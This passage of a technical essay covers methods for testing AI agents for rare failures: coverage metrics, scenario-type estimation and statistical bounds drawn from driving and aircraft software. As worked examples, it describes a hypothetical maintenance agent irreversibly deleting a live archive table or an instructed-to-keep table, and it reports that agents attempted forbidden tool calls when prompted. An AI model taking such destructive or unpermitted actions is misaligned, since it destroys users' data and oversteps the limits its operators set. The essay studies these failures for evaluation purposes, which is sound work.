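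The method came from the need to test a mission-critical system with a laptop and five peripheral devices, which people had to connect by hand. Its eight steps could be ordered in 40,320 ways, about 7,000 of them valid and distinct. The testers took a 12-row array for seven of the steps, adapted it to rules such as opening the application before running a scan, and found several errors that the order of any two steps could not explain. There is reason to expect the method to work elsewhere, because in NIST's review of failure reports, when order mattered, failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not necessarily immediately before.

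When testing an agent, testers can schedule only external events. They can't make the agent edit a file before it reads the documentation, for example. The original method also assumes that each event happens exactly once, but an agent may read the same file many times. Kuhn (2023) has since extended the idea to ordered series of input combinations, which suits systems that receive many inputs in turn.

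The assumption most likely to fail is that only the order of events matters, not the distance between them. Suppose the developer changes the request early in the run by adding "keep the old orders table", and later a tool returns a truncated list of the tables in use. If the list arrives five calls after the message, the message is still in the agent's context and the agent leaves the table alone. If the list arrives 140 calls later, the software around the model may have replaced the early messages with a summary to save space, and the summary may omit the instruction. If so, the agent sees a table that nothing seems to use and deletes it. In both runs d comes before c, so they count as the same case in the array, and a tester who ran only the short version would mark that case as covered.

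### Grouping states into classes

Testers can also describe the situations that arise during a run instead of the events. They choose a few features and group situations with the same values for those features into one class. For the maintenance agent, the features might be the kind of work it is doing (reading, editing, running tests, working on a database), the database it is connected to (none, test, live), whether its last command succeeded, and whether it has unfinished changes. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 classes and at most 2,304 moves from one class to another. Testers can aim to exercise every possible move, which is manageable compared with running 10^200 sequences.

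For conventional software, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) generate ordered tests from a diagram of states, with labelled arrows for the events that lead from one state to the next. The diagram usually comes from a specification, but testers of an agent would have to piece it together from logs, and many of its arrows would represent the agent's own choices. When no run reaches a class, testers can write a plausible history, set the files and databases to match, and start the agent from there. A fabricated history may lack the oddities that real runs accumulate.

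The grouping works if members of a class behave alike. Kuhn and colleagues made the same assumption in 2004 about ranges of input values: if the system handles one value in the range correctly, it handles the others correctly too. For an agent in the middle of a run, the assumption has to cover the past as well. The probability of a later failure, given the class and everything that happened before, must equal the probability given the class alone:

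P(failure | class, history) = P(failure | class)

Tests that cover all 48 classes and the moves between them can still miss a failure caused by a misreading early in the run. For example, at call 12 the agent reads a list of database tables and mistakes `customers_archive`, the only copy of closed accounts, for leftover test data. It writes the mistake into its working notes, then edits code correctly for 150 calls. At call 162 it is working on the live database, its last command succeeded and it has no unfinished changes. Testers have seen the agent in that class many times, and it has always behaved well, but its notes were always correct. This time it reads its notes, deletes the supposed test data and destroys the accounts.

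The testers could add a feature for whether the notes contain a false statement about the data. That doubles the number of classes to 96 and catches this failure, but they would have had to think of the feature beforehand. Ten such yes-or-no features bring the number of classes to 49,152, which is again too many to test.

Evaluators can test whether a class of situations is too coarse by taking two saved situations from it with different histories and letting the agent continue from each 200 times. If the agent deletes data in 30 continuations from one and 2 from the other, the history matters and the class needs dividing. Similar results from a few pairs are weak evidence that the class is narrow enough, since evaluators may not have saved the situations that would have shown a difference.

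### Cutting long runs into segments

Driving engineers avoid most of this difficulty by cutting journeys into scenarios of about ten seconds. A car carries little from one scenario into the next, mainly its position, its speed and what it has detected around it, and a tester can set these directly. Cutting up agent runs is attractive too. If a run of 200 calls is split into ten segments of 20, each segment has at most 10^20 action sequences, which is still far too many to run but vastly fewer than 10^200. A tester who wants to examine calls 161 to 180 also no longer has to run the first 160. Short runs also suit importance sampling, because its weights become more uneven with every additional step.

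If the segments are independent, testers can combine their results by multiplication. When segment i fails with probability pᵢ, the whole run fails with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If the failure probability in each segment is 1 in 10,000, this comes to just under 1 in 1,000, which is within the company's limit.

The calculation misses failures that start with the agent misreading `customers_archive`. Suppose the agent does this in one run out of a hundred, and half of those runs end in the deletion. The true failure rate is then at least 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. Yet every segment passes its test. The first passes because the agent deletes nothing in its first 20 calls, and a wrong line in its notes is not a failure event. The ninth passes because the testers start it with correct notes that they prepared themselves. The product formula has no term for errors in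 the notes carried from the first segment to the ninth.

One repair is to require that every statement in the agent's notes about the databases be true at the end of each segment. The first segment would then fail whenever the agent misread the list, and later segments could reasonably start from correct notes. Like the extra feature in the state classes, this requirement protects only against the kinds of carried-over error written into it.

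The other repair is to start each segment from situations that earlier segments produced, saving the files, the databases and the agent's complete history at every cut. This carries the wrong notes into later segments. But the testers must also keep the situations in their true proportions. If one run in a hundred contains the misreading and they save 50 situations at call 160, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 contains it, and running more continuations from those 50 will not recover it.

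## Measuring coverage and checking for missing scenario types

The company's 112 tests contain every triple of starting values, so its testers can report 100% coverage of triples. They could also count the tools the agent used, the written instructions that applied during the tests, or the branches of its software that ran, and each count would give a different percentage. All of these measure coverage of a known list, and the testers need data from real use to check that the list is complete.

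A coverage percentage is useful mainly if test suites that score higher also find more failures. Qin and colleagues found this link for combinations of inputs in ordinary software. Such evidence is scarce for driving and for agents.

### Coverage in driving

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, treat the operating domain as a volume. Each test stands for a small region of similar scenarios around it, and coverage is the ratio

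r = N_safe / N_domain

where N_safe is the number of different tests that the vehicle passed safely and N_domain is the smallest number of tests that would fill the domain. The result depends heavily on the size of the region. In the cut-in described earlier, three parameters vary. If each test stands for a tenth of every parameter's range, the domain needs 1,000 tests, and 950 safe results give 95%. If each test stands for a thirtieth, the domain needs 27,000 tests, and the same 950 results give 3.5%. Zhao and colleagues say they are "optimistically" assuming that the field will agree on a size. For an agent, it is hard to say what the region around a ticket would even be.

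The ratio also mixes coverage with performance, since an unsafe result lowers it as much as a missing test. In some scenarios no vehicle could avoid a crash, and testers have to identify these separately.

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) count categories instead of volumes. They used HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways that supplied the cut-ins in the first section. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cutting in or approaching a slower vehicle. They then measured coverage in four ways.

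| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Whether each category has enough examples with each property | 100% if 10 examples are enough |
| Time | Share of recorded moments that belong to a scenario | About 75% |
| Actors | Share of nearby vehicles with a main part in a scenario | 100% only up to 10 m ahead in the same lane |
| Actors over time | The same, for the whole time the vehicle is nearby | Similar or slightly lower |

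A tag is a property such as "truck" or "changing lane left". With 18 tags and ten categories there are 180 pairs, and the formula is

coverage(n) = sum over all pairs of min(n, examples found) / (n × number of pairs)

At n = 10 the result is 100%, because even the rarest pair has 12 examples. At n = 100, nine pairs fall short, but the published counts still give an average of 96.6%. That average alone doesn't show that one pair has 12 examples instead of 100.

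The time metric is easy to raise without learning anything. In the uncovered quarter of the recordings, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead brings coverage to 100% without any new data. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also bring it to 100%. A company could do the same for its agent by adding a ticket type called "other".

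Actor coverage is harder to inflate in this way. It falls below 100% once it includes vehicles 15 m ahead, because in a traffic jam the car in front of the leading vehicle can be that close, and no category treats that car as a main actor. It falls much further if it includes vehicles behind or in neighbouring lanes. An equivalent for the maintenance agent would be the share of the databases it touched that appear in at least one described scenario. A low value would point to specific databases that nobody had considered.

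In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues define scenario classes by combinations of features, such as a left turn at a junction with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing. Coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number possible. They ran 100 five-minute traffic simulations and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments. Coverage reached 100% after 12,233 segments when they used only features of the road and its signs, but only 26% by the end when they used all their features, leaving 3,702 classes unseen.

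More simulation of the same kind would have added little. In a version with 175 observed classes, 15 accounted for three quarters of the segments. On roads with several lanes, overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of segments, and every missing combination of traffic features included overtaking. Some of the missing classes may also be impossible, because the method's total is an upper bound on the number of possible combinations. A figure of 26% can therefore understate how much of the real domain the data cover, while a catch-all category overstates it.

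Neither experiment can show whether coverage predicts failures, because De Gelder and colleagues measured recordings of human drivers, and Schallau and colleagues classified simulated traffic without judging whether anyone drove safely.

### Tools, delegation and written instructions

Several papers from 2026 define coverage for agents. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, study systems in which several agents pass work to one another. They draw each system as a graph and list four kinds of item to cover: the agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools each agent must not use, and the routes by which one agent delegates to another. For each kind,

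coverage = items exercised by at least one test / items on the list

One of their examples is an airline's customer service system, in which one agent receives requests, one answers common questions and one changes seats. The last two agents have one tool each. That makes 13 items: three agents, two permitted links to tools, four forbidden links and four delegation routes.

For each item, a language model writes a customer request meant to trigger it. The testers run the request, and if it doesn't trigger the item, they give the model the result and have it reword the request, for up to five attempts in all. Across ten systems, the requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool links (69%) and 31 of 41 delegation routes (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the results for the individual systems add up to the counts given here. Most of the misses lay behind two or more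 handovers or involved agents with overlapping roles.

An agent may avoid a forbidden tool only because no request gave it a reason to call it, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote requests designed to elicit calls across the forbidden links. Agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 of 248 cases. A suite that tested only permitted links would not have looked for these failures. But the paper reports a single run of each evaluation and doesn't compare suites with high and low coverage, so it supports adding forbidden links to the list more than it supports aiming for a higher coverage percentage.

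Another test showed that a covered link can prove little. When a tool returned malformed data, the agent sometimes based a plausible-looking answer on it. The run still passed, because the test only required the agent to try the tool, avoid crashing, give a non-trivial reply and not show the customer the raw error.

The maintenance agent works alone with four tools. A single migration run could easily use all four, which would bring the coverage of permitted tools to 100%. It would be more useful to measure coverage against a list of forbidden actions, such as writing to a database that the ticket doesn't mention.

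Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, measure coverage of skills, which are reusable written instructions that an agent consults while working. They turn each instruction into a condition and an expected behaviour. For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas. A run covers an instruction if the condition arises, whether or not the agent complies. Coverage is the share of all instruction-run pairs in which the run covers the instruction.

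Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 such instructions from 202 skills attached to 87 benchmark tasks. They ran every task three times with each of five combinations of model and agent software. On average, the runs covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the instructions attached to a task. A language model labelled whether each instruction was covered, and it agreed with human auditors in 318 of 359 sampled cases.

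Successful runs covered about 10 percentage points more than failed ones, the opposite of what a tester would want from a metric for finding failures. This may be because an agent that gets further with its task meets more of the conditions, which would make this kind of coverage partly a result of the agent's performance. However, the combination with the lowest coverage, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, had nearly the highest success rate.

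The labels may be more useful than the percentage. Tan and colleagues reran failed tasks with more emphasis on the instructions that agents had violated. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded, though some might have succeeded without the added emphasis.

### Five dimensions in one number

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines five measures of coverage. The right-hand column applies them to invented results for the maintenance agent.

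| Dimension | Formula | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | 4 / 4 = 1.00 |
| Paths | Distinct paths seen / estimated number of paths | 60 / 140 = 0.43 |
| States | 1 − e^(−states seen / λ) | 1 − e^(−48/48) = 0.63 |
| Boundaries | Extreme input values tried / extreme values listed | 12 / 24 = 0.50 |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1 / 1 = 1.00 |

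A path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths are possible, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimator called Chao1 from ecology, where it serves to estimate how many species live in an area. If testers see d distinct paths, of which f₁ occur once and f₂ occur twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 100 short runs follow 60 distinct paths, 40 of them once and 10 of them twice. The estimate is 60 + 1,600/20 = 140 paths. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 145, and coverage falls from 42.9% to 42.1% even though the testers have seen one more path. The estimator fails for long runs because hardly any two runs of 200 calls will follow the same path, so f₂ is likely to be zero, and the formula would then divide by zero.

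In the formula for states, λ is the number of distinct states that testers expect for this kind of agent. If they expect the 48 classes from the previous section and see all 48, their score is only 63%.

Bhardwaj's overall figure is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product), which here is 0.67. For a given average, a geometric mean is lower when the scores are uneven, and a single zero makes it zero. Dimensions that are trivially complete raise it. The company supports only one model, and without that dimension its overall figure would be 0.61.

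*AgentAssay* states as a proposition that higher coverage leads to more detected faults, and cites its experiments as confirmation. The relevant experiment had 5,250 runs with five models, but the reported results cover tokens, cost and delay, and don't compare coverage with faults. In a later experiment on the cost of testing, every model passed every run, so a higher-coverage suite would have had no failing runs to find. Bhardwaj also says the evaluation leaves out agents that take hundreds of steps.

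### Coverage of the software around the model

The best evidence comes from a more traditional metric, branch coverage, which is the share of the code's decision outcomes that the tests exercise. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured branch coverage in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and permissions. They concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call and decides whether to allow it.

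They also inserted small artificial faults into this code and counted how many the developers' own tests detected. This share is called the mutation score. Across ten widely used open-source agents, average branch coverage was 41.18% and the average mutation score was 33.60%. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Agent | Branch coverage | Inserted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 83% | 71% |
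| Roo Code | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 51% | 53% |
| SWE-agent | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 25% | 25% |
| RD-Agent | 7% | 4% |

Across the ten agents, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.95. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. About 38% of the inserted faults were in places that no test reached, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting them.

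Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write additional tests. These tests raised branch coverage by about 25 percentage points on average. To check whether the tests would find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and directed each tool to test the code containing the bug. HarnessTester's tests detected 43 of them, compared with 2 for the best existing tool. A version without support for realistic test conditions gained only about half as much coverage and detected 15 bugs.

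The tool with higher coverage also found more bugs. But the tools' methods of writing tests differ in more than coverage, so coverage may not explain the result. Even HarnessTester missed 207 of the 250 bugs when it was given the locations to search.

One bug this kind of testing found in current software was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use is meant to remove passwords and similar secrets from its saved history, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list and wrote them to the file. For the maintenance agent, harness tests might find a permission check that ignores one form of database command. They can't measure how often the model would try to issue that command, because they typically use made-up model outputs.

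### Has every scenario type appeared?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask when engineers can stop collecting driving data. They model this as the coupon collector's problem, in which each recorded scenario is a random draw, each scenario type has a fixed probability of being drawn, and the goal is to see every type at least once.

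To account for types the engineers haven't seen, Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary type with probability p and scale down the observed frequencies so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared. It repeats this many times to find the number of draws that is enough in 95% of the repetitions. If the engineers have collected more scenarios than that without finding another type, they conclude that their list isn't missing any type with probability p or higher.

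| Known types | Source of the frequencies | Draws needed for p = 0.001 | Draws needed for p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, motorway | Invented | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| 45, motorway | Invented | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| 6, city | Recorded drives in the US | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| 30, city | Invented, with many rare types | 46,007 | 47,876 |

In the first three rows, the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, so it almost entirely determines the answer. A short calculation for that type alone gives nearly the same numbers. The chance of missing a type of probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The rule of three for failure rates uses the same arithmetic.

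The last row is different because 15 of its known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation runs until all of those have appeared as well. This makes the test stricter than necessary, because the engineers have already seen the known types. If they only want to know whether another type with a probability of 0.001 exists, about 3,000 draws are enough, whatever other types are on the list.

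In the first section, one ticket in 5,000 was a migration with a configuration file that pointed to the live database. The company would need about 15,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 300 tickets a week, that would take almost a year.

Passing the test also gives little information about how many rare types are missing in total. Suppose 1,000 types each make up one ticket in 10,000, so together they account for a tenth of all tickets. After 30,000 tickets, each type has a 5% chance of not having appeared, so about 50 will still be missing.

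### Estimating the share of unseen types

Good–Turing estimation addresses the total directly. It comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is

P(unseen) ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. To see why, take one ticket out of the collection and ask whether its type still appears among the rest. It doesn't if the type occurred only once. The share of tickets that would have been new in this sense is f₁/n, and the next ticket should be new about as often.

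Suppose the company sorts 3,000 past tickets into 60 types, of which 12 occur once and 8 occur twice. The estimated share of future tickets that will be of an unseen type is 12/3,000, or 0.4%, which is about one in 250. This estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.75%.

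The unseen types together may account for four in 1,000 tickets, which is four times the company's limit for failures, so they matter for the total risk. The coupon-collector test makes the same data look more reassuring, because with 3,000 tickets the company could say that any particular type that occurs once in 1,000 tickets would probably have appeared.

### The assumptions behind both methods

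Both methods assume the observations are independent. Tickets often aren't, because one project can produce dozens of similar requests. If the 3,000 tickets come from 150 projects and tickets within a project are much alike, the company has something closer to 150 observations. It could then expect to have seen types that occur in at least 2% of projects, which is a much weaker result than having seen types that occur in at least 0.1% of tickets. The driving data have this problem too. HighD yields more than 100,000 ego vehicles, but they drove at only six locations, often in the same traffic.

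A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how dependence can matter on the road. It switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service there, said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo's list of situations evidently included a car at a dark signal. The problem arose because hundreds of cars were in that situation at the same time, which a list of scenarios for one vehicle doesn't include. A company that runs 50 maintenance agents on shared databases should probably list some scenarios for the whole group.

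The second assumption is that the mix of types stays the same. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. The company can check for change by splitting its tickets by date. If the first 2,000 tickets contain 10 types that occur only once, Good–Turing predicts that about 5 of the next 1,000 will be of new types. If 40 of them are of new types, the mix has probably changed, and the estimate is of little use for next month's tickets.

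Finally, everyone has to agree on the types. Hauer and colleagues consider it usually easy to assign a driving scenario to a type, though they warn that the number of types automatic clustering produces can depend on how it measures similarity. With tickets, the estimate depends heavily on how the company defines the types. It is zero if the company distinguishes only its four ticket types, since it has seen them all, but it could exceed 50% if every combination of the ten parameters counts as a type, since a large share of the tickets may then be unique. Each figure is correct for its own list of types. Wiesbrock's advice on how finely to divide a domain applies here too, but the testers need test results to follow it.

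Sorting errors also have a large effect. If a language model sorts the tickets and wrongly gives 1% of them their own types, it adds 30 false types to the 12 real ones, and the estimate rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. The opposite error, filing unfamiliar tickets under the nearest known type, is more dangerous because it makes the list look complete.

Tests can also miss a variant that causes trouble, even if its type is on the list. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The Austin, Texas, school district had reported 19 such cases since the school year began. Any American list of traffic scenarios would include a stopped school bus, so neither the coupon-collector test nor Good–Turing would have indicated a missing type. Outsiders can't tell from the recall which variants Waymo had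 tested.

### Usage data for agents

To apply either method, testers need records of what people ask agents to do. Some developers publish summaries. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and a model classified 0.8% as irreversible.

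These figures are of limited use to the maintenance company. They are for single calls, because Anthropic could not link the calls from one run. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would contain 1.6 of them on average, but they more likely cluster in a few kinds of work. The summary also omits how often an agent had access to a live database without a backup, the combination the company most needs to know about. And it covers many different agents, whose mix of work may be very different from the company's ticket queue.

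The company's own logs are a better source if they record the relevant conditions. A ticket system stores the text of each request, but usually not the state of the backups or the database named in the configuration file at the time. The company would have to start recording these before it deploys the agent, and count again after deployment in case the mix of tickets has changed.

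## Bounding a failure rate by ordinary sampling

If the company's logs record the relevant conditions, its testers can estimate the agent's failure rate directly. They draw tickets at random from the logs, so each kind of ticket tends to come up about as often as it does in the logs. For each ticket, they recreate the files, databases and backups, run the agent once and check whether it irreversibly deleted data without authorisation. If k of n runs fail, the estimated rate is k/n. This method, ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, requires no theory of why the agent fails, but it takes many runs when failures are rare.

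### The rule of three

Suppose the testers see no failures. The estimate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. The calculation is the same as for an unseen scenario type. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So n clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company's limit of one failure in 1,000 runs requires 2,995 clean runs, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

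The 95% describes the test rather than this particular agent. It means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete the series without a failure at most 5% of the time.

Each failure increases the number of runs needed to show the same bound. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The testers also have to fix their plan in advance. If they plan 2,995 runs but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

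Fixing the fault and continuing the count is worse, because the repaired agent is a new system and the repair may have introduced another fault. An agent also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails once in 20,000 runs fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

### What the runs cost

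The table shows how long a hundred machines would take if they worked around the clock.

| Limit | Clean runs needed | Ten-minute runs | Ten-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 hours | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2 days | 125 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 208 days | 34 years |

The cost grows in the same way. Assuming a ten-minute run costs $2 and a ten-hour run costs $100, 30,000 runs would cost $60,000 at ten minutes each and $3 million at ten hours each. Checking the results adds to the cost, because the testers watch the databases for a day after each run. A hundred machines finish 14,400 ten-minute runs a day, so the testers would need to keep about that many sets of databases at once. Still, ordinary sampling looks affordable for the company's own limit.

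The same sample gives a much looser bound on the failure rate for rare kinds of work than on the average. Since 1% of tickets are migrations, 30,000 runs include about 300 of them, and if none fail, we can conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 100 migrations fail. If migrations later grew to 10% of the work, their failures alone could raise the overall failure rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the original bound.

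### Miles of driving

The same arithmetic gives much larger numbers for cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent trial. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

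More ambitious claims need far more driving, while claims about more frequent events need less:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

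The company could also count a more frequent event. Suppose it counts every unauthorised deletion, including reversible ones, and sees none in 1,500 runs. Such deletions then happen in at most 1 in 500 runs. If only 1 in 20 of them would be irreversible, the bound on the failure event is 1 in 10,000, using a twentieth of the runs needed to test for that event directly. This works only if the 1 in 20 holds for the deletions the agent makes, which it would not if the agent also deleted backups.

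A developer still has to justify the limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems, does this in an example about emergency brakes that activate without cause. The standard divides the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, adjusts the result by a safety factor, and converts it into a required test distance. The conversion assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate.

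If the company's developers handled 15,600 tickets in a year and accidentally destroyed data three times, their rate would be 1 in 5,200. By the same reasoning, showing that the agent does no worse would take about 15,600 runs without destroying data. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed proposals for reducing the distance cars must drive. They found substantial gaps in every one and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

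### Very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem long before engineers of automated cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

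Butler and Finelli also described an exception for systems that rarely receive input, because the amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the system handles in the period the claim covers. If a system received one input a month and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

The maintenance agent is closer to this exception than to flight control. It handles about 15,600 tickets a year, so a limit of one failure in ten years means 1 in 156,000 runs. The testers would need about 467,000 clean runs, which would take a hundred machines a month. But if a vendor served many companies with an agent that made ten million runs a day, and wanted at most one failure a year, it would need about 11 billion clean runs. Those would take 100,000 machines two years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the agent before they finished.

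Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about future use. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For runs, this means that after 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is only 50%. To have a 95% chance of a year without a failure, the company would first need 296,400 clean runs, which is 19 times its yearly number of tickets. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer could accept a claim far beyond the test evidence only if they already believed it strongly.

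Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected later readers' view that this was a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test software and the method of judging results then became more important. If there is a 5% chance that the company's simulated databases hide some deletions, another million runs on them will not reduce that chance.

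### Using what is known before the test

The rule of three ignores everything the testers know about how the agent works. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a Bayesian method that uses such knowledge cautiously. Assessors state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of beliefs consistent with that statement. For 95% confidence in a limit p after a clean record, the result is approximately

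n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In the driving example, assessors who are 90% confident that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

With the company's limit of 1 in 1,000 and target of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires 755 clean runs at 90% prior confidence, about 2,970 at 50%, and about 5,190 at 10%. The figure at 50% is almost the same as under the rule of three, so the prior saves a lot of testing only if it is already strong.

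For cars, such confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle and be verified separately by engineers. The company's equivalent might be a short program that blocks every deletion unless a current backup exists. People can inspect and test that program in the usual way, which they can't do with the model. Without such a safeguard, 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be hard to defend.

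A strong prior does not eliminate the need for extensive testing after a failure. For a stricter limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the cautious method requires 3.88 billion miles after one death in testing, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

The method also applies to updates, which matter because developers change agents often. Being fairly sure that an update is harmless is not enough to carry over most of the old version's evidence. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the strong prior applied to the old version. For the company, the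 equivalent figures are about 200 and 1,900 runs.

### Long runs and the failure rate per step

If an agent has a constant probability h of causing a failure at each step, its probability of failing somewhere in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the probability is about 0.2% over 200 steps, which is twice the company's limit. Over 2,000 steps it is about 2%, and over 20,000 steps about 18%. To stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000 over 200 steps, the agent can fail at no more than about one step in 200,000.

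Counting steps instead of runs does not reduce the amount of testing needed. For example, 3,000 clean runs of 200 calls contain 600,000 clean steps, which bound h at 1 in 200,000 and the failure rate per run at 1 in 1,000, the same as before. Testers could collect the same number of steps from 30,000 runs of 20 calls, but the result would apply to long runs only if h stayed constant.

The best evidence on this is data on whether agents complete their tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time people need for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, so that the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. The 80%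 horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and they could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%.

Ord and others later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tickets have a failure rate of 1 in 100 per step and the other half 1 in 10,000. At the start, the average rate is about 1 in 200. After 200 steps, most runs on hard tickets have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is about 1 in 775. The average rate has fallen by a factor of about four, although the rate for each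 ticket hasn't changed.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, then succeeding four times at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes should therefore be four times shorter than the horizon for one. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data. Under Zhao's model, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

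Zhao's analysis gives this reading mixed support. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in the older of two METR datasets, and for three of five in the newer one. When the analysis used only tasks for which METR had timed people, the newer data showed no clear rise for any of ten models. No model showed a clear fall. Even a clear rise could mean only that the time people take understates the difficulty of long tasks, and Zhao calls for experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

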